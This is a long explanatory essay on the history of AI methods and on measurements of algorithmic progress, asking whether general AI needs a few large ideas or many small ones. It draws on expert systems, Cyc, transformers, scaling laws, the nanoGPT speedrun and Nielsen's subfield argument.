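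The General Problem Solver never got far beyond puzzles. Someone first had to describe each problem for it, listing the objects, the possible actions and the differences each action could reduce. For most real problems, writing that description is the hard part. Search also became impractical as problems grew, because the number of possible plans multiplies with every step, as it does for AIXI. Puzzles had made the method look stronger than it was because they have few objects and exact rules.

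In the 1970s, Edward Feigenbaum and others at Stanford concluded that specialist knowledge mattered more than general reasoning. They interviewed experts and turned what they heard into rules of the form "if these findings, then this conclusion". MYCIN, an expert system that recommended antibiotics, had about 500 rules. In a blind evaluation published in 1979, judges rated 65% of its treatments for meningitis acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five specialists on the Stanford faculty. Companies bought many expert systems in the 1980s. One that worked out which parts a computer order needed saved Digital Equipment Corporation tens of millions of dollars a year.

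These programs were useful, but they contained no knowledge beyond their rules. Douglas Lenat, the computer scientist who started Cyc, used to tell a story about a medical program that diagnosed his rusty car with measles. Rules also became harder to manage as they multiplied. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) describes builders who adjusted the fourth and fifth decimal places of a rule's certainty so that it would slightly outweigh another rule. Lenat thought this became unmanageable once dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules.

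Prolog, a programming language that appeared in 1972, gave researchers a second chance to use logic. A Prolog programmer states facts and rules, and the computer answers questions by searching for a proof. Given that Ann is Bob's parent, Bob is Carl's parent, and a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can work out that Ann is Carl's grandparent without further instructions. In 1982 the Japanese government launched the Fifth Generation project to build computers around this kind of programming. These computers were meant to make between 100 million and a billion inferences a second, at least a thousand times more than a typical workstation of the time.

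The project ran until 1994 and cost about 57 billion yen, or roughly $320 million. It produced working machines, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that few people wanted special ones. To run logic on many processors at once, the researchers used languages in which the program commits to one rule and can't go back to try another. These languages gave up much of the search for proofs that had made Prolog attractive. A June 1992 *New York Times* report, reproduced by Thayer Watkins of San José State University, lists the training of hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers among the benefits. The Fifth Generation is a warning about relying on compute, because faster inference can't supply facts that nobody has entered.

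Lenat's own early programs looked even more promising. In 1976 his Automated Mathematician started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb. It rediscovered the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes), then stopped finding anything interesting. Lenat and John Seely Brown explained in 1984 that much of its success came from the programming language Lisp. A small change to a short Lisp program for a mathematical function often produces another meaningful function, but the same kind of change to a rule of thumb usually produced nonsense, so the program couldn't improve its own methods. Lenat designed a successor, Eurisko, to solve this problem. It won a national science-fiction wargame tournament two years running, with fleets that no human player would have chosen, but it too eventually stopped making progress.

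*Neural Networks and Deep Learning* mentions Prolog, expert systems and Eurisko, which had also looked exciting, as reasons to discount the promise of deep learning. Such systems were hard to judge even firsthand. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) recalls wondering whether a demonstration really proved something or was only a trivial, perhaps unwitting, cheat.

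A method's success on new kinds of problems, without someone writing in the knowledge for each, is better evidence that it could lead to general AI than a good demonstration. The older methods did badly by this standard. Deep learning was already doing better when Nielsen wrote. He describes a network that learned seven video games from the screen image, without knowing their rules, and outplayed human experts at three. This makes deep learning a stronger candidate than its predecessors, though a method can work on many problems and still fall short of general AI.

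### Cyc and the store of facts

Lenat decided that learning programs stop making progress because they know too little, since people learn "at the fringe" of what they already know. In 1984 he began Cyc to supply the missing knowledge. He planned for people to enter about a million everyday truths by hand, after which the program would know enough to start reading and learning for itself in the mid-1990s. The entries included the facts that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter but half a table is not a table. People rarely write such things down because readers already know them.

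By 1995 Lenat's team had spent a person-century writing roughly a million axioms about 100,000 concepts. The work also led them away from general theories. The rule that you can see people's noses but not their hearts fails during heart surgery and in the dark, so the team stopped keeping all facts in a single pool and assigned each fact to particular contexts, such as a wedding or a camping trip. They also wrote several small models of time instead of a single general one. In their work, common sense looked much like what Marr called a Type 2 problem.

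Lenat argued against learning from text, but he underestimated what word statistics could do. His case rested on sentences such as "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence," where "they" means the police. If "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. Lenat held that word statistics can't settle which group is meant, whereas anyone who knows a little about police and demonstrators finds the question trivial. By 2019, language models trained on large amounts of text and then on similar examples got about 90% right on a standard set of such sentences, on which guessing scores 50%.

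Cyc never reached the stage of learning mostly by itself. Liu's *Yuxi on the Wired* sums up the project as 40 years, 30 million rules, 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years. *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018) calls it impressive but brittle. Questions in ordinary language never quite matched Cyc's precise symbols, and every application needed its own adjustments. Cyc was eventually used commercially. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), it identified a possible case of insider dealing by inferring that two people who had once sat next to each other must know each other. But its staff still prepared it for each job by interviewing specialists, much as the builders of expert systems had done.

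However, Cyc was a poor experiment. *Commonsense Reasoning, Commonsense Knowledge, and The SP Theory of Intelligence* (2016) quotes a complaint that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could do, so outsiders can't tell how much of its trouble came from the logic, the choice of facts or the way one company ran the work. Some specialists rate it more highly. In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus quotes the AI researcher Ken Forbus, who credits Cyc with the first demonstration that symbolic reasoning can capture significant portions of common sense.

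Lenat was probably right that a general machine needs an enormous stock of everyday knowledge, and he may even have underestimated how much. If each of Cyc's 30 million rules takes a generous 200 bits, the total is 6 billion bits. A network of 200 billion parameters holds about 500 times as much, though some of that capacity is surely wasted. Lenat also claimed that people had to encode this knowledge by hand before a machine could learn more, which language models have shown to be false. However, *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) notes that the knowledge in a language model is mostly implicit, so it is hard to guarantee when the model will use it.

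### The ideas in a language model

Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron, an early trained network, adjusted its weights after each mistake, so nobody had to write rules for telling one pattern from another. But it had only one layer of adjustable weights, so it could only add up evidence for and against an answer. It couldn't learn "one or the other but not both", because two inputs that each count in favour must count even more strongly together. Adding a layer between the inputs and the output removes this limit, but a wrong answer doesn't show which units in that layer caused it.

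Backpropagation solved that problem by calculating how much each weight contributed to the error. The Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying calculation in 1970, without applying it to neural networks. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation famous in 1986 by showing that the middle layers could learn useful features of their own.

Networks with many layers remained hard to train because the slopes tended to shrink as they passed back through the layers. The units then in common use could multiply a slope by at most a quarter, so after ten layers it would be at least a million times smaller unless large weights made up for it. Units that pass the slope on unchanged when active largely removed this difficulty, and graphics processors, chips designed for video games, supplied cheap computation. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and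 Hinton trained a network of 60 million parameters on 1.2 million photographs, using two of these chips for about six days. The network's top five guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the next best team. Most of the ingredients were old, including the convolutional design, which grew out of research in the 1970s.

Translation posed a different problem, because networks squeezed a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers and lost the details of long sentences. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio solved this with attention, which let the network draw on every part of the sentence. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google kept attention in their 2017 transformer but did not process the words one after another, so graphics processors could work on every position in a training passage at once. The design was new,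 and much of its success came from how well it suited the hardware.

Most training at the time needed labelled examples, which cost money, but any text supplies its own answers if the task is to predict the next word. In 2018 OpenAI pre-trained a transformer this way on thousands of books, then adapted it to separate language tasks with far fewer labelled examples. Text prediction was an old exercise, and Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of English text in 1951. But networks trained to do it learned a surprising amount besides prediction.

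Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported scaling laws for language models in 2020. Each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by about 11%, and this pattern held over many factors of ten. A scaling law is a measurement and doesn't improve a model directly, but it let laboratories judge whether a larger model was worth the cost before paying for it. DeepMind revised the balance between model size and training text in 2022 with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed one four times its size. Both used about the same compute, but Chinchilla trained on more than four times as much text. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* attributes progress from 2018 to 2023 to the simple growth of data and model size.

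A model that only predicts text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions occur in its training data. To fix this, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to predict which they prefer. Reinforcement learning then uses those predictions to score the model's answers. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

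Human judges are slow and can miss errors in a long proof. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result, so developers can run reinforcement learning on millions of attempts. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, wrote out long chains of reasoning before it answered. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, described a similar method in January 2025. Its model improved from 15.6% to 71% on a US mathematics competition during training, with no worked examples to copy. Trial and reward is one of the oldest ideas in AI, but a weak model almost never solves a hard problem, so there is nothing to reward. The method became useful for such problems only after pre-training had produced models that sometimes succeeded.

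| Idea | An early version | Leading systems depend on it | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained networks | 1958, the perceptron | 2012 | 54 |
| Backpropagation | 1970, Linnainmaa's calculation | 2012 | 42 |
| Deep networks on graphics processors | 2009, at Stanford | 2012 | 3 |
| Attention | 2014, for translation | 2017 | 3 |
| Pre-training on text | 2008, on Wikipedia | 2018 | 10 |
| Scaling laws | 2017, at Baidu | 2020 | 3 |
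| Learning from human feedback | 2008, for the game Tetris | 2022 | 14 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable results | 1992, for backgammon | 2024 | 32 |

Historians could argue over most of these dates, but several ideas were in print for decades before anyone had the compute, data or starting model to make them work at scale. This matters for any count of missing ideas, because some of the ideas that general AI still needs may already exist in papers that few people now read.

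Other ideas helped and then fell out of use. Nielsen dates modern interest in deep learning to 2006, when Hinton and others showed how to train deep belief networks, which can generate images as well as recognise them. These networks had gone out of fashion within a decade. Long short-term memory units, introduced in 1997 to stop slopes from shrinking in networks that read word by word, were standard in language research until transformers replaced them. A history of what it took to build today's systems should probably include such ideas, even though they are not parts of the finished systems.

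### Two lists of very different lengths

The blogger Scott Alexander counted six landmarks in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026): neural networks (1950s); the multi-layer perceptron (1967); modern deep learning (2010); the transformer and the language model (2017); learning from human feedback and chatbots (2022); and chain of thought, with more computing while answering (2024). He doesn't list backpropagation or scaling laws separately.

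Alexander treats AI systems as a family tree, and he chose his landmarks to ask how recent an ancestor general AI will share with current chatbots. Yann LeCun, for example, thinks the first general systems may use deep learning but not language models, so on Alexander's tree they would branch off between 2010 and 2017. Alexander needs only the main forks to answer his question, so he can leave out the developments between them.

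The Median Group, a small research organisation, made a far longer list in 2018. It counted as an insight any fundamental advance in understanding that lets a system do more without using more resources. *More Insight Timelines* describes the list as a timeline of all the insights required for current AI, going back to China's Han dynasty. Such a list would contain entries like a method for solving simultaneous equations that appears in a Chinese textbook from that period and that computers still use.

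The two lists differ mainly in where they start and how much each entry covers. Alexander counts "modern deep learning" as a single landmark, but it covers many separate advances under the Median Group's definition. That definition also excludes graphics processors, because they add resources, and includes centuries of mathematics. The old mathematics makes the list longer but gives little indication of what is missing, because any future researcher will already have it. The count of eight ideas traced above is close to Alexander's six and Karpathy's seven program parts, but this isn't independent confirmation, because all three counts group the details at a similarly coarse level.

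Any public list is also incomplete. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, design, data or training method, and other leading companies now publish much less than they used to. DeepSeek's reasoning model suggests that the main idea behind OpenAI's o1 was simple enough for another laboratory to arrive at within months. Smaller unpublished ideas may matter more in total. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* raises the possibility that the remaining path to general AI will be a long grind, with no key insights identifiable even in hindsight.

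### The Bitter Lesson and its critics

The main lesson of the record, according to the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), is that general methods that use more computation win in the long run, by a large margin. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first, but then progress levels off and a method based on search or learning overtakes the program with much more compute. Sutton says researchers keep making this mistake because compute hardly changes during a typical project, so adding knowledge seems the only way to improve. Over a slightly longer period, computation becomes far cheaper.

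Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Chess is less clear-cut than he suggests. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching about 200 million positions a second, but it evaluated those positions using thousands of features that people had chosen. Go supports his argument better, because DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing itself. In 2017 it won all 100 games against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, which had learned partly from human games. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained expert knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

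Later research in computer vision further supports Sutton's argument. He said that modern vision networks still built in convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector all over an image. A year later, Google researchers cut images into patches and gave them to an almost unmodified transformer. It did worse than convolutional networks after training on about a million images, but matched or beat them after pre-training on 300 million. With enough data, designers no longer needed to build in the assumption that an object remains the same object wherever it appears in an image.

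Language processing has more examples of parts that experts once considered necessary. For decades, programs began by analysing sentences with a hand-built grammar. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that good automatic translation was impossible because a machine would need a universal encyclopedia to understand "The box was in the pen", where "pen" means a child's playpen. *Natural Language Processing* (2012) reports that Lenat thought a base of common-sense knowledge like Cyc's was indispensable. Language models translate well with no hand-built grammar, list of word senses or database of common sense. This is a reason to be wary when an expert lists the components that current systems lack. Systems may really need what those components provide, but a network may be able to learn it.

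The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week. He argued that human ingenuity had moved from the contents of programs to the design of networks and the preparation of their data. The sequence from backpropagation to the transformer supports him, since people had to invent each step. Sutton doesn't deny this, but he objects to building in what we know about space, objects or other minds. He wants people to invent methods that can discover such things. His essay is about which kind of idea lasts, so it is consistent with needing many general methods.

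It is also unclear how far the lesson extends. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks where the boundary lies and what tools people will need beyond it. In all of Sutton's cases, systems could either practice easily or learn from plentiful examples. Sutton doubts that language models clearly illustrate his lesson. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they use massive computation but also absorb a great deal of human knowledge from their training text, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

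Compute has certainly made up for some missing ideas. In 2009 a chess program on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires at grandmaster level while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth of the rate of IBM's Deep Blue. IBM had won without finding these better methods of search and evaluation. Something similar may be true of language. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. People must have a more efficient way of learning, a better starting point, or both.

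Engineers don't need systems to learn from few examples when they have trillions of words or millions of checkable attempts to train them on. They have much less data for tasks like running a laboratory or raising a child, where an attempt takes months and leaves little written record. A missing idea about how to learn from few examples could hold them back on these tasks.

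## Measured gains: a few large ideas or many small ones?

A list of the ideas behind current systems doesn't show how much each one contributed. Two or three may account for nearly all the progress, or dozens of small improvements may together have contributed more. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on the blog Overcoming Bias in the second half of 2008, and a research institute later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

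After a live rematch in 2011, Hanson summed up the dispute in *Debating Yudkowsky* on Overcoming Bias. He thought it depended on how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into the general design of minds are. Yudkowsky expected large ones. He thought a team that found one could build a system that was better at thinking in general, and that system could then find the next insight before anyone else. By Hanson's account, Yudkowsky's reasons included humans' complete dominance over chimpanzees, the tendency of people who do well at one kind of mental task to do well at others, and people's systematic mistakes in reasoning.

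Hanson replied that culture explains human dominance without any large change in the brain's design, and that mistakes may be a tradeoff for thinking quickly with few resources. He expected most progress to come from many small improvements, as it does in other kinds of innovation. He thought future machines would get their abilities mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources". He cited Lenat, who had concluded from Eurisko that the main obstacle was missing knowledge rather than design. He also thought that most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computation.

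Both men argued largely from analogy, because there were few measurements of what individual ideas in AI were worth. Researchers have since made some.

### How to measure a gain

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Suppose a model needs 300 units of compute to reach a certain loss, and a new method cuts that to 100, a threefold gain. If a second, independent method halves the compute to 50 units, the total gain is sixfold, because independent gains multiply.

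Because successive gains multiply, ten improvements of 26% each are worth about as much as one tenfold improvement. To divide the credit fairly, researchers compare the logarithms of the gains, which can be added together. On that scale, a tenfold gain accounts for half of a hundredfold total improvement.

One way to estimate progress is to compare models that already exist. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on Wikipedia articles or on Penn Treebank, another standard collection of text. They fitted a formula of this form:

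`loss = (A / N^α) · e^(−a·t) + (B / D^β) · e^(−b·t)`

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, t is the publication date in years, and the fit determines the other letters. The first term is the error from having too small a model, and the second is the error from having too little text. Both shrink as the date advances. If a 2020 model has a lower loss than a 2015 model of the same size with the same amount of text, the formula attributes the difference to the date.

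The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over nine years, that interval implies a gain of between about 190-fold and nearly 17-million-fold. Ho and colleagues extrapolated a gain of about 22,000-fold for 2014 to 2023, though they never saw one that large directly in their data. They also estimated that 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance came from scaling rather than better methods, which fits Hanson's remark about running old methods harder.

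Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) later used a broader measure of performance in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They placed each model's capability and each test's difficulty on one scale, so that a model scores 50% when the two are equal. This lets them compare old and new models that never took the same test. Their estimate of the gain in efficiency was higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

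Anson Ho, who worked on both studies, describes their weaknesses in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The error bars on the published estimates run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His best guess, which includes training after the text-prediction stage, is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so there are few models to compare. The 2024 formula also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make progress look up to nine times faster than it was.

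Even a precise rate wouldn't show how many ideas produced it, because the date in the formula stands for every improvement at once, including better training text. Researchers need experiments to measure how much individual ideas contributed.

### Removing ideas one at a time

In an ablation, researchers remove or reverse one component of a system, retrain the system, and measure how much more compute it needs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues did this with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They adjusted the size of the training steps for each altered version to make the comparison fair.

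| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling numbers before each layer's work | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 times |
| An optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 times |
| Rotary encoding of word order | The original transformer's encoding | 1.44 times |
| A newer response function for the units (SwiGLU) | An older one (GeLU) | 1.17 times |
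| A newer schedule for shrinking the training steps | Older schedules | Under 1.05 times |

Multiplying figures like these exaggerates the total. The team expected that reversing four of the changes together would reduce efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but they measured a factor of only 1.33 (or 2.7 when they compared single training runs instead of fitted trends). They liken reversing one change to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would run worse than a complete Model T because its other parts no longer suit the engine, so the test would overstate the modern engine's benefit.

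The full set of changes, including the move to transformers from long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), made training 7.9 times more efficient at this scale. Even when the team added estimates from other papers for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better data, the total stayed under 100-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

### Why the gains grew with scale

Much of the gap could disappear if some ideas are worth more in larger models. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million, and compared how quickly each improved. Text is never fully predictable, so they set aside 1.9 of the loss as impossible to remove and fitted a curve to the rest:

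`loss − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)`

C is the compute, and α measures how quickly the removable loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so a tenfold increase in compute cut the removable loss by about 19% for the transformer and 14% for the LSTM. When an LSTM gets ten times more compute, a transformer needs about five times more to match it, so the transformer's compute advantage nearly doubles. That advantage was 7.9 times at a loss of 5.3 and 29 times at a loss of 4.4.

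The curve doesn't show what causes this difference. A likely cause is that the LSTM compresses what it has read into a fixed-size summary, a limit that attention removed. If so, the experiment may understate the transformer's advantage, because its passages were only 128 tokens long.

The balance between model size and data also matters more at larger scales. Under the scaling rule that Kaplan's group published in 2020, a developer with a thousand times more compute would build a model about 155 times larger but use only 6.5 times more text. Under the Chinchilla rule of 2022, both grow about 32-fold. The two rules give similar results at the small budgets that Kaplan's group tested, but well beyond that range the 2020 rule wastes more and more compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching rules instead of testing it, and assumed that developers had followed each rule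 while it was current.

They then extended the trends to a typical large training run of 2023, with about 1.3 × 10²² operations. The move from LSTMs to transformers gave a 352-fold gain, the better balance 3.7-fold, and the improvements that don't depend on scale 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, transformers account for 72% of it, the balance for 16%, and everything else for 12%.

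The exact total is unreliable. Epoch AI objects that the trends were measured on very small models and extrapolated about five orders of magnitude beyond them. Changing the difference between the two values of α by up to a quarter in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860 times, even when the curves still match the measured loss at the small end. The LSTM may also look worse than it should, because few people have tried to tune large ones. Similarly, researchers long believed that plain gradient descent was much worse than newer optimisers for transformers, until one group found settings that nearly closed the gap.

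The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues estimated a much smaller gain from the transformer, 7.2 times, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. But its formula only allowed the transformer to reduce the loss by a fixed percentage, so it could capture little of any advantage that grows. The growing gap between the two designs in the experiments is better evidence on this point, even if the figure of 352 is wrong.

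If gains do grow with scale, a steady rate of algorithmic progress doesn't require a steady supply of new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers, all built the same way. Their efficiency improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because larger models benefit more from the transformer design, but it doesn't improve at all when measured against ordinary transformers.

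### Better data

Hanson also claimed that content would matter more than design. AI researcher Beren Millidge similarly argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that the term "algorithmic progress" is misleading because the gains it describes come mostly from better training data.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author named Han tested this by training small models with different combinations of public model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. The newest data improved results as much as using 12 times the compute, and the newest design as much as using 3.7 times. Together, they were equivalent to about 15 times the compute over the six years, or 1.57 times a year. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44 times, so these gains overlap in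 compute terms too.

Most of the gain from data came from choosing better pages from much the same crawls of the web. The newer collections do this by, for example, training a small classifier to predict which documents will improve a model. This takes a lot of work but perhaps only a few ideas. Patel and Han expect such selection to matter less in large models, which can hold text of uneven quality. They also warn against dismissing the work on design, because much of it made it possible for developers to use more compute. A change that stops a huge training run from breaking down may show no gain in a small one.

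The text is an enormous amount of human content, though no one entered it fact by fact as Lenat planned. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score the 2008 predictions, includes a comment that gives Hanson this point because the most useful systems rely heavily on imitating human experts. The same commenter gives Yudkowsky a point for expecting developers to retrain their systems without reusing much of the old ones.

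### The nanoGPT speed record

The clearest record of small improvements comes from a public contest to train a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2 as fast as possible. Contestants use eight graphics processors, and the model must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. Everyone can see and reuse the winning code.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the race's history and found that 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. The average record was therefore less than 5% faster than the one before. According to a post by Wang (2026), the time was down to 77 seconds by June, after a slight improvement by a system that automates AI research.

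Progress was uneven. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record time fell to three minutes by January 2025, hardly changed for half a year, and then fell another 20% in three months. One of the largest single gains, 30%, came when a contestant adopted FlexAttention, a newly released software tool for computing attention efficiently. Two other early records in the project's log made cuts of similar size, and one of them combined four separate changes. Muon, an optimiser invented for the race, cut the time by about a fifth when it first appeared.

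METR judged how original each change was, with help from an AI model. Simple or moderately difficult changes account for a factor of about 21 in the 31-fold speedup, and deeper ideas for the remaining factor of only 1.5. Contestants took many of the changes from elsewhere. Methods used unaltered from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted methods gave 3-fold, and inventions made during the race gave 1.6-fold. The share of inventions rose to a third of the records after January 2025, presumably because contestants had already used the existing methods that were easy to borrow.

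The race's rules favour this result, so it supports Hanson less strongly than it seems to. Model size and data are fixed, and the race began with a transformer, so nobody could gain much by changing scale or inventing the transformer. Gundlach, who analysed the same race in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, estimates a gain of about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026 for models of this kind, and finds no idea in the race whose value clearly grows with scale. The race's founder expects some of the tricks not to work at all in larger models, though the developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 did adopt Muon. The record also leaves out failed attempts, so it can't show how many ideas people had to try.

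The measurements suggest that the gains came from a few large design ideas and many small improvements around them, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected than to what Hanson expected. But Yudkowsky's argument also requires large ideas to give their discoverers a sudden lead, and these did not. The transformer's advantage grew over several years as companies spent more on compute, and other laboratories could copy the design from a published paper.

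### Lines of code

Minimal training programs show how little code the main ideas take. Henry notes in *Microgpt.dev* that Karpathy's minimal language model of 2015, built on an older kind of network, had about 112 lines of Python. The 2026 transformer takes 200. A decade of research added fewer than 90 lines to the minimal program, and some of those replace a mathematics library the older program used. Line counts can also fall without any new idea about learning. *The Illustrated MicroGPT* quotes Karpathy on cutting his program from 243 lines to 200 by simplifying how it does backpropagation.

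At 50 characters a line, the program's 200 lines come to about 80,000 bits. The 4,192 parameters it trains take about 67,000 bits at 16 bits each, so the program is slightly longer than the parameters of this small model. The parameters of a 200-billion-parameter model are 40 million times longer than those 200 lines.

Real training systems need far more code. The PyTorch library alone has well over a million lines. Companies don't publish the length of their own programs, but a complete system of ten million lines would take 4 billion bits at the same line length, about one eight-hundredth the size of the weights. Nearly all of the extra code would be for speed, reliability and data handling.

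The efficiency that Karpathy left out of his file makes a large practical difference. Training a model like those in the nanoGPT race takes on the order of 10¹⁸ operations. If plain Python performs a million operations a second, it would need more than 30,000 years, while the fastest contestants finish in under two minutes. Most of that difference comes from graphics processors and the software that runs them, rather than from theories of learning.

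This affects Nielsen's doubt that a program of up to a thousand lines could produce artificial intelligence. If the thousand lines must include everything down to the processor's instructions, he is almost certainly right, but for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. If the program can use standard libraries, the limit is much looser. Karpathy's 600-line program already trains useful models, and the two ideas that account for most of the measured gain fit easily into it. Attention takes a few dozen lines, and the Chinchilla rule needs only a choice of two numbers. Whether Nielsen's doubt is justified then depends on whether general AI needs ideas of a different kind, which we can't tell from code length.

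### What a gain in efficiency leaves out

All these figures compare ways of reaching a level of performance that the older method could also reach, at least in principle. In practice, a large enough saving creates abilities that nobody could otherwise afford. Without a 3,360-fold saving, a training run that now costs $10 million would cost over $30 billion. But if the older method stops improving before reaching the same performance, no amount of compute is enough, and Gundlach and colleagues note that the gain is then undefined. Their totals therefore can't include an idea that makes something possible for the first time, however important.

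Some of the most useful recent ideas fall partly or wholly outside the measurements. Training on human feedback makes a model more helpful without reducing the compute needed for text prediction. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to models that reason before they answer was equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, but they leave it out of their own total. Continual learning is harder to capture because timing in the nanoGPT race stops when training ends, so a method that let the model keep learning afterwards would not improve its time.

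Small tests can also understate the value of the ideas they measure. According to Epoch AI, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was only about sixfold at 10¹⁵ operations, and in some earlier studies the LSTM was more efficient at small scales. A design with much greater potential could therefore look mediocre in a small experiment today, and its inventors might have no reason to test it at a larger scale.

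## Whether a field's subdivisions show how much theory it has

Promising results had misled AI researchers before, so Nielsen wanted another way to judge how far a set of ideas might go. In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, he suggested looking at how the people who work on them organise themselves. He thought that a science with a great deal of theory divides into specialities because nobody can master all of it, and deep learning had hardly divided by 2015. This is how he got from "many, many deep ideas" to "several decades". The argument has six steps:

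1. Organisations design systems whose structure copies the way their members communicate. This is Conway's law.
2. In science, the influence also runs the other way. Deep ideas accumulate until no one can master them all, and researchers then divide into subfields around them, as doctors did in medicine.
3. The complexity of a field's social structure is therefore a rough measure of how powerful its ideas are.
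4. In 2015, deep learning had a few deep ideas, a few overlapping conferences and hardly any well-developed subfields.
5. General AI needs many deep ideas, so a field that can build it will contain many interrelated disciplines.
6. Deep learning had no such disciplines, so it was at least several decades away from general AI.

Nielsen calls the measure "rough and heuristic" and the argument "tentative", and he thinks "it's too early to say".

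The claim that general AI needs many deep ideas was a hunch. No count of subfields can support it, because the count describes the current field rather than what general AI would require. If general AI needs only a few more ideas, a field with few subfields could find them. At most, the count could show how many deep ideas deep learning already had.

### Conway's law

Melvin Conway, a computer programmer, published his law in a 1968 magazine article, which Softpanorama's *Conway law* reprints. He pictured a system as a network of parts, each designed by some group, with a link between any two parts that have to work together. The designers of linked parts must have agreed on how those parts would work together, while the designers of unlinked parts had nothing to discuss. The links between groups therefore match the links between parts. In one of his examples, an organisation assigned five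 people to write a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) for the language COBOL and three people to write one for ALGOL. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three.

Conway put "proof" in quotation marks when he introduced this reasoning. By his account, reposted on dotat.at, the *Harvard Business Review* had rejected the article because he had not proved his thesis.

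Even if Conway's law holds, it doesn't support Nielsen's inference that a field with few subfields has few deep ideas. Conway noted that one group may design several parts of a system, in which case the organisation's structure is a simplified version of the system's, with those parts merged into one. The number of groups therefore gives a minimum number of parts but no maximum. Similarly, a field with few subfields could contain many deep ideas.

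Nielsen fills this gap by arguing that a field has to divide once it holds more than one person can learn. That is plausible, but one person can learn a lot. Physics students learn the basics of mechanics, electromagnetism, thermodynamics, relativity and quantum mechanics in about four years, and each of those subjects contains several deep ideas by Nielsen's standard, so an undivided field could hold dozens. A field's subdivisions can at best show whether its theory is too large for one person to learn. They can't settle much of the dispute over general AI, which is about whether it needs a handful of ideas or a few dozen.

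### How often organisations and products match

Researchers now call Conway's claim the mirroring hypothesis. Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies of it in *The mirroring hypothesis* (2016). Of these, 68 only checked whether the links between people matched the links between parts, and 50 of those 68 covered firms and industries. The match was clear in 35 of the 50, partial in 11 and absent in four.

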